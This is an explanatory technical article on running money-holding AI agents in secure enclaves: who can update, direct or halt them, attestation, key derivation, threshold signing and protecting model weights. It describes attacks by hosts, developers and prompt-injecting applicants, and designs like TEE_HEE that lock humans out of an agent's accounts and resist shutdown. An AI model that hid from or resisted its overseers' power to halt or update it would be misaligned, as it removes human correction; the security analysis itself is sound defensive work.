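# Key management for AI agents in secure enclaves: who can update, direct or halt them

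## What an enclave holds for an agent, and the three powers over it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email or signing a payment. Some agents hold their own money. Since 2024, developers have placed such agents inside trusted execution environments, or enclaves. An enclave is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. An agent in an enclave can therefore keep a secret from the company that owns the computer, and even from the people who wrote the agent.

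Even if an enclave keeps an agent's secrets, someone may still be able to replace the agent's code, limit what it pays out or switch it off. Anyone about to deposit money with the agent needs to know who that is.

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical agent pays grants from a $10 million treasury, up to $50,000 a day. A language model reads the applications and picks the recipients, and the agent sends them money without a human approving each payment. It therefore meets the definition of an "autonomous financial agent" in *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that trade and pay. The definition excludes tools that wait for a person to confirm each transaction.

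*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, divides an agent into a model and a "harness", meaning all the software around the model. For questions of control it helps to cut the harness a little finer. The example agent has:

- a model, whose parameters (the policy weights) turn an application into a decision;
- instructions, the standing text that sets out what the fund supports;
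- a memory of past applications and grants;
- a control loop, which gathers context, passes it to the model, carries out the chosen action and records the outcome, the cycle that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as the mark of an agent;
- credentials, chiefly the private key that signs payments.

On an ordinary server these are files and running processes, and the administrator can inspect any of them. The credentials may be the easiest to find. *MalTool* (2026), a study of attacks on agents through malicious tools, notes that agents commonly keep them in a plain settings file called .env.

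The administrator's access comes from the way computers layer their software. The operating system sits beneath the programs it runs, and a hypervisor (the software that splits one machine into several virtual ones) sits beneath the operating system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields meet, explains that each lower layer can see and control everything in the layers above it. So the host of the example agent could copy the key and empty the treasury. It could also make less noticeable changes, such as deleting a past grant from the agent's memory so that the same applicant gets paid twice, or adding a line to the instructions that favours a friend.

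Little changes when an agent rents its model from an outside company. The provider gains some power over the agent, since it can close the account. The host never sees the model's weights, but it can still send the agent's questions to a different model or rewrite the answers. For this reason, *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main adversary. The attacks it lists include replacing the model, altering inputs, and forging or suppressing outputs. Some of this has already happened. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise tokens or approve salary payments.

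### What an enclave changes

Lower layers of a system can normally see everything above them, but they cannot see inside an enclave. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, and the operating system and hypervisor cannot access it. If the developer puts all five parts of the agent inside, the host can run the machine but cannot inspect the agent.

This would be of little use if outsiders had to trust the host's word, because a host could run an altered copy of the agent on an ordinary server and claim that it was in an enclave. The industry definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) therefore requires an *attested* environment, one that can prove to outsiders what it is running.

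The proof relies on a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file and that, for practical purposes, no other file shares. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, stresses in its documentation that changing a single bit of the code changes the measurement completely. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that code with a given measurement is running in a genuine enclave. The signature traces back to the chip manufacturer's key, so the host cannot forge it.

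Suppose the developer of the example agent publishes the source code. A depositor reads it, builds it on her own computer and gets a measurement that begins 7f3a. She requests an attestation from the running agent, and the signed reply also contains 7f3a, so the agent that holds the money runs the code she read. A month later the developer changes one number, setting the daily cap to $500,000. The new build has a completely different measurement, which begins c91e. The enclave is still genuine and the signature is still valid, but the measurement no longer matches, so the depositor knows that something has changed. To find out what, she would have to read the new code.

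Real systems work in much the same way, with more fields. AWS's *set up attestation*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud, lists six measurements for each enclave, including a hash of its image file. Customers don't have to compare measurements by hand, because AWS lets the owner of an encryption key set a rule that allows an enclave to use the key only if its attestation matches stated measurements. Many of the later methods for updating agents build on that rule.

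A matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. If the published program contains a command that prints the private key for the developer, the enclave will run that command. The proof doesn't cover anything outside the enclave, such as a rented model, and an enclave can't prevent the machine from being switched off. Allen and colleagues add that the designs now common in servers aim to stop attackers who work through software, and protect much less against someone with tools and physical access to the hardware.

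### Private keys, smart contracts, multisigs and DAOs

Most agents that hold money in enclaves hold it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and agree on. Four blockchain terms come up often.

A **private key** is a secret number used to produce signatures. A blockchain moves money out of an account only if the transfer is signed with that account's key, and it cannot distinguish the rightful owner from a thief who has copied the key. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the key a bearer asset for this reason, and points out that nobody can reverse a transfer once it is final on the ledger.

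A **smart contract** is a program on the blockchain that every participating computer runs by the same rules. It can hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents* that no single party, including the person who put the contract there, can alter or stop it unless its code grants that power. The main thing to check when reading a contract is whether its code grants anyone that power.

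A **multisig** is an account that acts only when at least k of its n signers approve. If three of five must approve, a thief with one key can't use the account, and the group can still use it after losing two keys.

A **DAO** (decentralised autonomous organisation) is an organisation whose members vote on decisions and whose smart contracts carry those decisions out. Votes are usually proportional to tokens held, so someone with 30% of the tokens has 30% of the votes, however many people hold the rest.

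### Update, execution and halt

Control of an agent in an enclave also usually rests with a single key, a multisig or a DAO. This list comes from a developer at a decentralised cloud provider, whom Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed along with a dozen others in the field for *Trustless Autonomy*. He said his company's key management offers "single key, multisig, or on-chain DAO rules to govern updates and execution". Because he was describing his own company's product, his account is good evidence of what suppliers offer but poor evidence of how well it works.

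His sentence names two things to govern, updates and execution, and leaves out a third. "Control" of an agent covers at least these powers:

| Power | What its holder can do to the example agent |
|---|---|
| Update | Replace the code, the instructions or the model |
| Execution | Decide which payments go through, for instance with a daily cap or a list of allowed recipients |
| Halt | Stop the agent |

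On an ordinary server, the host holds all three powers, but an enclave can divide them. An early case is TEE_HEE, an agent that people from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots released in 2024. It posted on the social network X and held a key to an Ethereum account. According to Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, the program generated its own passwords inside the enclave, and its developers could neither post in its name nor change its code. Nobody therefore held the power to update it. Power over execution lay with the code in the enclave and with a model that the developers had to trust, supplied by an outside service, OpenRouter. The developers kept the power to halt the agent, and said they could shut down the one machine that ran it. They also programmed it to print the account's credentials to a log after seven days, and a human could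 then take the account back.

Other designs divide these powers differently. *Dstack* (2025) describes a framework for running software in enclaves that puts updates under a multisig. A new version of the code gets the application's secrets only once enough designated key holders, such as core developers, security auditors and community representatives, have signed it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) deals with execution. It argues that a plain private key suits agents badly because it gives its holder unlimited power, and that spending caps and lists of approved recipients should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the agent's own software misbehaves. An owner could set such limits without any say over the code. In both designs, a third party, the host, can still turn off the machine.

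The power to update is the strongest of the three. New code normally runs with the old code's key, so whoever can update the example agent can direct its payments by shipping a version that pays an address they choose. They can also halt it by shipping a version that does nothing. Only a limit outside the agent, such as a cap in the smart contract that holds the treasury, survives a hostile update. The power to halt is much weaker because it can't move money, though it can leave $10 million stuck if no one else can sign.

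*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate and seal their own keys in an enclave, so that no one, including the deployer, can extract the keys or sign in the agent's place. It calls such agents "sovereign". This is right for an agent like TEE_HEE in its first week, but it is wrong, even on the same hardware, if somebody can approve new code that receives the old keys, because that person can have the agent sign whatever they like.

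### What a wallet does not do

Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". *Intelligence autonomy* is the capacity to act on perception, learning and experience rather than follow fixed rules. *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people mean when they call a smart contract autonomous. Today's agents have plenty of the first but not necessarily the second, since an administrator can shut down the servers they run on. People who sell wallets for agents often claim that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive by itself and is therefore autonomous. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the field's misconceptions and trace it to confusion between the two meanings.

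A wallet makes the agent no more intelligent and no harder to stop. On their account, it only lets the agent pay without a human approving each transaction, which software connected to a bank can also do.

"Execution autonomy" is broader than the power over execution in the table above, because it concerns every kind of interference, including updates and shutdowns. On an ordinary server, the example agent has no execution autonomy, even with its own wallet and a $10 million balance. An enclave protects it from tampering by the host, but the host can still cut the power. Grigor and colleagues call an agent's autonomy "nominal" as long as the host can override, impersonate or manipulate it. Their system lets outsiders check that an output came from the agent, but they acknowledge that it cannot make the host deliver the output.

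### Who could cheat the example agent

Four parties are involved with the example agent. The *developer* wrote the code and will probably want to fix it. The *machine host* rents out the computer with the enclave. The *depositors* put up the $10 million. The *token holders* vote in the DAO, if the agent has one. Some may be depositors, and others may have recently bought their tokens on the open market.

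The developer has the most to gain. He could take the whole treasury by hiding a payout in an update, or slightly change the instructions so that the agent steers grants towards friends for years while its decisions look like ordinary judgement. The developer in Hu and colleagues' study who named the three kinds of control asked how depositors could trust that nobody had put a back door in the agent. He proposed an enclave plus cryptographic proof of each decision. An enclave shuts out the host, but it shuts out a developer only if he has also given up the power to update the agent or shares that power with people who will refuse him.

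The enclave reduces what the host can gain from $10 million to whatever it can get by causing delays. The host can hold back some applications so that others arrive first, or switch the machine off and ask for money to switch it on again. If it finds a way to break the hardware, it can again gain the $10 million.

Depositors can also cheat one another. Any of them can apply for grants under a false name, with an application worded to manipulate the model. Security researchers call such manipulation prompt injection, and Algithami lists it among the threats to agents that transact. With the cap at $50,000 a day, such a fraud would need 200 days to drain the treasury, and somebody may notice before then. Depositors who can halt the agent and withdraw can also stop it just before it pays grants it has already promised.

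Token holders could vote for code that pays them the treasury. Buying enough votes to win is profitable whenever it costs less than the $10 million those votes unlock.

If the money goes missing, it may be hard to say who is at fault. Hu and Rong argue that agents of this kind spread responsibility across designers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies and investors, so that none of them clearly carries it. The example agent's host could not see inside the machine. Its developer may have had no power to change the code alone, and the token holders may have approved a hash without reading what it stood for.

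## Creating and storing the agent's private key

The example agent's private key is a random 256-bit number, and anyone who has ever held a copy can spend the $10 million. It is safest if the enclave creates the key itself and depositors wait to send money until they have checked that it did.

### Generating the key and proving whose it is

An Ethereum private key determines a public key, and the public key determines the account's address. Reversing either step is computationally infeasible, so the agent can publish its address without exposing the private key.

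Depositors still need to know that the address belongs to the agent. Attestations have a free data field for this purpose, and the program in the enclave chooses what goes in it. In Intel TDX, a technology that turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave, the field holds 64 bytes. For the example agent, the procedure is:

1. The program in the enclave draws a private key at random and computes the address.
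2. It requests an attestation from the processor, with the address in the free data field.
3. The developer publishes the attestation and the source code.
4. A depositor checks the manufacturer's signature, compares the measurement with the one from her own build, and compares the data field with the address.
5. If everything matches, she sends the money.

If the developer left the address out of step 2, a fraudster could copy the agent's genuine attestation from its website and post his own address underneath. zkSecurity (2025), a security firm that audited the dstack framework for its developer, Phala, describes the same attack on web connections, where an attacker reuses a valid attestation with his own key.

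An address takes up only 20 of the field's 64 bytes, so the depositor can ask the agent to add a random number she has picked. This shows that the attestation is new, not one that somebody saved before an update. A code sample in Phala's developer kit similarly puts a user's name and a one-time number in the field.

The processor signs whatever data the program supplies. A program that copies an address from a settings file into that data gets an attestation just as valid as that of a program that generated the key, so the depositor has to find the line in the source code where the key originates. She should also find out where the randomness comes from, because a host that can guess the key doesn't need to read it from the enclave. IPTF, an Ethereum project that publishes design patterns for institutions, warns that an enclave without a strong source of randomness may produce keys that are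 predictable or not unique.

### Imported keys and early deposits

Developers may import a key because the agent already has a wallet with a history, or because another contract recognises only the old address. The tools also make importing easy. In dstack, for example, a developer can encrypt settings, including a private key, on their own computer so that only the enclave can read them.

This hides the key from the host but not from the developer, who had it first. Copies may remain on his laptop, in a backup or in a chat with a colleague. Even if he believes he deleted them all, no attestation can confirm it.

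A depositor can check the published configuration for signs that the developer imported the key. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, the measurement of a dstack application covers the names of the settings that the program may read. A name like AGENT_PRIVATE_KEY should worry her. The configuration doesn't include the values, so she can't tell what value the developer set or whether he later changed it.

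In IPTF's pattern, the enclave generates the key if the hardware has a strong source of randomness. Otherwise, the key has to come from outside under a controlled process. An institution that has to migrate an old key can also import it, for instance from a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys). For most agents, it is simpler to generate a new key and transfer the money to the new address.

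Sending money before checking is risky even if the developer is honest. Phala supplies a simulator so that developers can test programs without enclave hardware. The program requests its key in the same way, but the simulator is ordinary software, and whoever runs it can learn the key. A developer could mistakenly give out an address left over from such a test, since it looks like any other address. If the depositor notices before sending money, the developer can fix the mistake and publish a new attestation, but after that she has to hope that the developer returns the money.

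Before making the large deposit, she could also send the agent $100, have the host restart the machine, and check whether the agent can still spend the money.

### How TEE_HEE took over an email and an X account

By changing the password, an enclave can take over an account that people once controlled, provided that it also closes every other way in. It can't take over an address like this, because the private key for an existing address can't be changed. TEE_HEE, the 2024 agent from Nous Research and Flashbots, took over an email account and an X account this way.

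The builders wanted to remove a doubt about other AI accounts, whether a model had really generated the posts. The operators of truth_terminal, a popular AI account, posted the model's output by hand, so followers couldn't verify where it came from. Nous Research points out that promising to forget the password wouldn't have helped, because people can't forget things on purpose.

The takeover started with the email account, since anyone who can read an account's email can usually reset its password. The builders gave the enclave the login for a mailbox at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery address. A browser running inside the enclave then:

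- checked that the mailbox had no recovery options and gave it a new random password;
- logged in to X and set a new random password there as well;
- made the Cock.li mailbox the contact address for the X account;
- removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions.

The sessions mattered because a browser already logged in on a developer's laptop might have kept posting without the new password. Finally, the program obtained an access token, a credential that let it use X through the official software interface, and posted every 30 minutes. The Ethereum key needed none of these steps because the program generated it in the enclave and never passed it to an outside service.

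Right after resetting the X password, the program requested an attestation with the account's username in the free data field. The attestation also contained a hash of the virtual machine's image, the state of the firmware, and signatures leading back to Intel. The builders argued that an attestation with this username could exist only once the agent had sole control of the account. That is true if the code did what they described, so anyone relying on the attestation had to read the code and check that it matched the hash. Their announcement invited readers to do so and linked to the code at the end, but it still read "TODO" in three places where it should have linked to the necessary files.

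The proof did not cover the actions of X or the email provider, Cock.li. X can suspend an account or give it to somebody else. Cock.li's staff could presumably have reset the mailbox's password and then used the mailbox to reset the X account's password.

Releasing the credentials to the log on day seven, as planned, would let the administrator recover the account or pass it to a new AI. It would also make the attestation misleading, because a human would have the password even though the signature was still valid and the username was still there. Only someone who had read the code and knew the launch date would notice. Nous Research doesn't explain how the enclave measured the seven days, and a host able to push the clock forward would have got the password early. For an account that matters, encrypting the credentials so that only a named person can read them would be safer than printing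 them in a log.

The virtual machine had no administrator login, so before day seven the builders could do nothing to it except shut it down, which would also have stopped the timer. The only copies of the passwords were in the enclave and the recovery options were gone, so nobody would have got back into the accounts unless the machine could restart with its stored data intact.

Nous Research's account is a launch announcement by the people who built the agent, so it describes what they planned for day seven, not what happened. It doesn't mention releasing the Ethereum key, and anyone sending coins to TEE_HEE had to accept that the coins might stay there.

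### Surviving a restart

A restart wipes the enclave's memory, including the key. An agent meant to last for years needs a way to recover the key, and there are two common methods.

The older method is **sealing**. The enclave encrypts the key under a secret that only its own chip can compute, and the host stores the encrypted file on an ordinary disk. After a restart, the same program on the same chip computes the secret again and decrypts the file. The source code of Fuchsia (2019), a Google operating system, defines such a secret as one that the processor derives from a key built into the hardware. The same inputs always produce the same secret on one device but a different secret on another.

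Sealing works without any outside service, but only the machine that sealed the key can decrypt it. If the processor fails, or the cloud provider moves the agent to another computer, the encrypted file is useless and the $10 million can't be moved. *Dstack* adds that in Intel's older SGX enclaves nobody can replace the built-in root key, so a chip that has leaked it once stays vulnerable even after a software fix. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* recommends keys that live on one machine only for development, testing and small deployments. A developer could export a backup, but he would then have a copy of the key, with all the problems of an imported one.

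The host can also replace a sealed file with an older version. This doesn't change the key, but the same file may hold the agent's records. Suppose the agent has paid out its daily limit of $50,000 and the host restores that morning's file. The agent would see that it has paid out nothing that day and could pay another $50,000. *Dstack* suggests a counter that goes up with each important change, so that the program can refuse any file older than the last one it knows of. The program has to keep the latest count somewhere the host can't reset it, such as on a blockchain.

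The second method uses a **key management service (KMS)**, which runs in enclaves and gives secrets to an application after checking its attestation. The KMS calculates the agent's key from one master secret, the root key, whenever an approved copy of the agent requests it. If the machine is destroyed, the developer can start the agent on another approved machine, where it gets the same key. The agent can also decrypt a backup of its stored data there, if one exists, because the decryption key comes from the same service.

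EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS* describes a similar service from another supplier. Each application gets a fixed list of words from which it can compute its wallet, and the supplier promises that the application can recover its secrets after a hardware failure.

### Calculating the key from a root key

A key derivation function turns one secret into many. Cryspen's *Key Derivation*, a formal version of an internet standard, defines the usual one, HKDF, in two steps. *Extract* turns a secret into a random-looking key of fixed length, with an optional extra value called a salt. *Expand* combines that key with a label and produces as many bytes as the application needs. Together:

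    HKDF(secret, label) = Expand(Extract(salt, secret), label, 32 bytes)

In dstack the agent's wallet key takes two rounds, here in simplified form:

    application key = HKDF(root key, application ID)
    wallet key      = HKDF(application key, path)

The path is a name the developer picks, such as "wallet/ethereum". The same inputs always give the same wallet key, and changing one letter of the path gives an unrelated key. Nobody can calculate the root key from a wallet key.

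The application ID and the path are usually public, so the secrecy of the wallet key depends only on the root key. Anyone who obtained the root key could calculate the wallet key of every application that the KMS serves.

The address stays the same through an update only if the application ID does, and the descriptions of dstack differ about that ID. In *Dstack*, the ID is a hash of the application's code and configuration. Phala's *Key Management Protocol* also derives keys from a hash of the application, and treats every update as a change of keys. Under that design, fixing a typo in the example agent would leave the $10 million at an address the new version couldn't sign for, unless the old version moved the money first.

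The software behaves differently. zkSecurity's audit found that the ID is by default a hash of the *first* configuration, shortened to 20 bytes, and that later updates don't change it. Phala's current instructions for updates use as the ID the address of the application's governance contract (the blockchain program that lists which code may receive keys). According to those instructions, key derivation depends on this ID, not on the hash of the current configuration. With either kind of ID, the example agent keeps its address through an update.

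| Change to the example agent | Its address |
|---|---|
| It moves to another approved machine | Stays the same |
| It gets new code under the same application ID | Stays the same |
| The developer changes the path | Changes |
| The developer deploys it again under a new application ID | Changes |
| The developer uses a different function to turn the derived key into a wallet | Changes |
| The KMS gets a new root key | Changes |

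Some of these changes are easy to make by accident. Phala's *Get a Deterministic Key* advises developers to put a version number in the path. This is sensible for encryption keys, but changing v1 to v2 in a wallet's path gives the agent a new, empty account. The old path still produces the old key, but the agent may miss a few payments before anyone works out what happened.

Phala's first wallet function used the derived bytes directly as an Ethereum key, and the newer one hashes them first. Phala now calls the old function insecure and tells developers whose agents hold money to run both wallets until they have moved the funds.

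Replacing the root key takes more planning. *Dstack* describes a handover period in which both root keys work, so that applications can re-encrypt their data. An agent with a wallet would have to send its money to a new address before the KMS destroys the old root key.

The drawback of the stable ID is that someone has to decide which new code inherits the key. *Portrait of a TEE*, a post on the Flashbots forum, explains why a measurement can't identify an application that runs on several machines and changes over time. It describes an application as whatever a given process governs, and that process is usually a group of people. For the example agent, this process decides which code gets the key.

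### Checking a key that came from a KMS

If the wallet key comes from a KMS, the depositor has to check both the agent and the KMS. The agent still puts its address in an attestation, but the KMS can calculate the same key, so a back door in the KMS would undo the protection.

*Dstack* describes the checks for its own system. The depositor starts with a public contract that records the measurement of the KMS and the attestation of its first machine, and compares these with the KMS's published source code. She then checks the agent's code against its governance contract and asks the agent for an attestation that contains its public key. The KMS signs each application's key with its own root key, so she can also trace the agent's key back to that root key.

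She should also ask how the KMS stores the root key. *Dstack* describes two options. In the first, every KMS machine has a full copy, so the service can recover as long as one machine survives, but an attacker who breaks into any one of them gets the key. In the second, each machine holds a share of the key. An attacker needs a set number of shares to learn anything about the key, but if too many machines are lost, the key can't be recovered from the remaining shares.

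Most of this is the supplier's own description. zkSecurity's audit is independent, but its list of reviewed components includes only the software in the application's virtual machine and the system images. The KMS that holds the root key is not on the list.

### Cloud key services, obfuscation and proofs

Nous Research says that only an enclave can give an agent exclusive ownership of its accounts. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, considers how an agent could keep its money safe while running on a server that an attacker may control. It proposes enclaves but also obfuscation, threshold signing and proof-checked signing, and a reply adds cloud key services.

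A **cloud key service** is the easiest to set up. The agent sends each transaction to a service such as Amazon's, which signs it and never reveals the key. The owner can restrict who uses the key and from where. Keeping the key inside the service prevents its theft, but an attacker who controls the agent's server can use the agent's login to get his own transactions signed. For a $10 million treasury, that is nearly as bad as theft of the key. The protection is much stronger if the service signs only for an attested enclave, as Amazon's can, though the owner of the cloud account may be able to relax that rule.

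**Obfuscation** would hide the key inside the program. In theory, indistinguishability obfuscation could scramble the agent's code so that an attacker could run it but never extract the key. According to the post, current versions are far too slow and use far too much memory for many real uses. Even a fast version would not stop the host from copying the scrambled agent, running it a thousand times on made-up applications, and submitting whichever signed payment it preferred.

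**Proof-checked signing** uses a SNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computer ran a given program correctly. The user publishes a fingerprint of the agent's code on the blockchain and keeps the private key on a phone. For every payment, the server sends the phone a proof that this code produced the payment, and the phone signs only if the proof is valid. One reply improves on this by replacing the phone and the key with a smart contract that holds the money, checks the proof and then pays.

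The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed to produce such a proof for a large language model. The post recommends the method mainly for simple agents or for parts of an agent's logic. The example agent could prove that a payment was under $50,000 and went to a registered applicant, but probably not that the model had picked the best application. A proof also doesn't show that the inputs were real. If the host can choose the random numbers that the model uses, the host can rerun the agent until a friend wins and then produce a valid proof that the published code chose him.

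Another reply suggests that agents may not need a secret. If an enclave can prove that the right code produced a payment, a contract could accept the proof instead of a signature. This would protect the money from attacks that leak an application's secrets but leave its code intact. The chip would still sign its attestations with its own secret key.

### Threshold signing and models that disagree

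In threshold signing, several machines hold shares of a private key and can sign together without putting the whole key in one place. The forum post suggests running a full copy of the agent on each machine, so that the copies agree on a payment and sign it jointly. With five machines and a threshold of three, an attacker who breaks into two still can't sign.

In the post's version, the user creates the key and hands out the shares, so at least one person has seen the whole key. This may suit someone investing her own money. For a treasury with many depositors, the machines should generate the shares among themselves.

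Agreement is harder if the agent is a language model. A signature covers the exact contents of a transaction, so payments of $12,000 and $12,500 to the same applicant are different transactions. All the signing machines must arrive at the same recipient and exactly the same amount.

Copies of a language model don't reliably produce the same output. At each step a model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random. The developer can set the software to take the most likely piece every time, but different processors may add the same rounded numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals, which can change the choice when two pieces are almost equally likely. Once two copies differ by a word, the rest of their answers may differ too. The copies may also receive different inputs, for instance if a new application reaches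 one of them a second before the others.

Suppose each of five copies has a 60% chance of choosing the most likely payment, and the other answers are all different. If the copies decide independently, at least three of them agree about 68% of the time. If the depositors require four for more safety, the chance of agreement falls to about 34%.

The copies could try again until enough of them agree, but disagreement also helps an attacker. Whenever two honest copies favour one applicant and two favour another, an attacker who controls the fifth can use its single share of the key to decide who gets the money.

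The developer can make the copies more alike by fixing the hardware, the software and the random numbers, and by giving every copy identical inputs. He can also have one copy propose a payment and the others answer only yes or no to whether it follows the fund's rules. This makes agreement more likely, but whoever controls the proposing copy can choose any application the others would accept.

Even perfect agreement among the five copies doesn't protect against manipulation. If an applicant writes a text that tricks one copy into paying him, it will probably trick the other four, since all five run the same model.

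A more practical arrangement runs the model once and splits only the key. The model proposes a payment, and several enclaves with different operators each check it against fixed rules, such as the daily cap, before adding their part of the signature. These rules give the same answer on every machine. IPTF notes that serious custody systems typically distribute keys across enclaves run by independent parties, and would limit a single enclave to pilots and keys for day-to-day operations. A thief would then have to break into several operators' machines to steal the example agent's key. The machine that runs the model could still influence who gets up to $50,000 in grants a day.

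## Protecting the model weights and instructions

The host of the example agent supplies the disk from which the enclave loads its model. If the program loads whatever file it finds there, the host can replace the model with one trained to favour applications that contain a certain phrase. The agent will then pick the host's friends who use that phrase and sign the payments with its own key. The key never leaves the enclave, and every signature is valid. Adding a sentence to the instructions or a false entry to the memory of past grants could have the same effect with less work.

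### Secrecy and integrity

A company that has spent millions of dollars on training wants to keep its weights secret, because it can't recall a stolen copy. The depositors care more about integrity, meaning that nobody can swap or edit the weights. According to Nous Research, an agent's accounts and keys need both secrecy and integrity, while its model, memory and control loop can be public as long as nobody can tamper with them.

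An open-weight model, which anyone can download, needs protection from tampering but doesn't need to be kept secret. It is also easier for the depositor to check, since she can hash her own download and try the model on made-up applications. Applicants can also test the model this way, and may keep trying until they find a wording that works.

If the weights are secret, the depositor gets the hash of a file she can't read. She can tell that the model hasn't changed, but not what it does. Allen and colleagues point out the same problem with secret code. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which an enclave runs an agreed set of tests on the secret model and publishes a signed statement linking the model's hash to its score. Each later answer carries the same hash, so the depositor knows that the model judging applications is the one that was tested, though how much she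 learns about what it does depends on the tests.

### Loading the weights into an enclave

For the example agent, the procedure is:

1. The developer encrypts the weights file and puts it on ordinary storage. With an open-weight model he can skip the encryption.
2. He writes the hash of the unencrypted file into the agent's configuration, which the measurement covers.
3. The enclave starts and sends its attestation to the KMS that holds the decryption key.
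4. The KMS checks the measurement against its approved list and releases the key over an encrypted connection.
5. The program decrypts the file, hashes it, and stops if the result differs from the hash in the configuration.
6. If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the program checks that chip's attestation before copying the weights to it.

Step 2 is easy to leave out. The sample configuration in dstack's documentation names a model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a software image labeled "latest", but gives no hash for either. Both names refer to files on other people's servers. If the owner of either file replaces it, the next restart may load the replacement while the configuration's text, and therefore its hash, stays the same.

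The enclave's measurement also needs to cover the rest of the disk. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of companies that secretly substitute cheaper models, describes how to build an enclave that serves a model. The basic measurement covers the core of the operating system and its start-up settings, but the builder has to take extra steps to include the programs on the disk, such as the one that hashes the weights.

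Step 6 is needed because a GPU is a separate chip, and an enclave in the main processor doesn't protect its memory. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs. A verifier then checks two reports, one from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's about the GPU.

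Running a model too large for one GPU can again require some trust in the host. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested servers with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. In these servers, the host runs the software that routes data between GPUs. A customer can verify each GPU but not that software or its routing tables. A depositor can avoid this gap by choosing a model that fits on one GPU.

### How much a confidential GPU slows the model

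*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that confidential mode caused a small slowdown on the H100, an older NVIDIA chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on the same chip. The figures below compare output with confidential mode on and off.

| Source | GPU | Model | Workload | Output lost |
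|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests a second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | Steady text generation | 13.0% |
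| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Steady text generation | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Long answers, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B | Software as shipped | 35–39% |

Wang and colleagues give their own losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower figure.

The spread is so wide because the delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, and each transfer needs encryption and a fixed set-up time. The GPU itself hardly slows down, and Yin and Wang measured its arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed. Software for serving models makes many small transfers, which have to queue in confidential mode instead of overlapping. Turning off one scheduling option raised the output of Qwen3.6-27B in one test from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens (pieces of text) a second, compared with 4,522 without protection.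 Large batches and long inputs also help, because the GPU then spends more of its time calculating. *EnclaveX* (2026) confirms this on another chip, the H200.

The lowest figures come from people with a commercial interest. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Most of the B300 results are also single runs. The dstack documentation, which lists Yin and Wang among the original contributors, calls the effect on GPUs "negligible". Yin and Wang's measurements support that for a lightly loaded server but not for a busy one.

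Any of these losses would be tolerable for the example agent. At the 27.6% loss, an hour of reading applications would take about 83 minutes. Restart time may matter more. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the loader.

An agent that doesn't need to run fast could also do without a GPU, which would leave the depositor with one chip manufacturer to trust instead of two. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 inside enclaves on Intel processors, which slowed it by roughly 5–11% on one processor and 12–24% across two. They found that this can cost less than renting a confidential H100.

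### When the model runs somewhere else

Many developers avoid all this by putting only the agent's loop in the enclave and calling a model over the internet. According to Nous Research, TEE_HEE, for example, kept its accounts, memory database and loop in the enclave but sent its prompts to OpenRouter, which passes them on to model providers.

TEE_HEE's attestation therefore covered the program but not the model. From the attestation and the source code, a follower could check that the program sent its questions to OpenRouter and posted the replies, but not which model had written them. OpenRouter or a provider behind it could have used a cheaper model, added its own instructions or had an employee type the answers, even though TEE_HEE was meant to prove that no human was writing its posts. If the example agent were built like this, someone at the model provider could choose who receives up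 to $50,000 a day.

A provider's signature on its answers doesn't prove which model produced them. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a study of fraud-detection models, considers recording a model's hash on a blockchain and having the server sign each answer together with that hash. It concedes that a compromised server could still run a different model. Such a server could attach the expected hash to the other model's answers.

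An attested inference service puts the model server in an enclave of its own. The agent's program can then do three things before it acts on an answer:

- compare the server's measurement and the hash of its weights with values written into the agent's code;
- encrypt its question so that only the enclave it has just checked can read it;
- verify a signature that covers the hash of the weights, the question and the answer.

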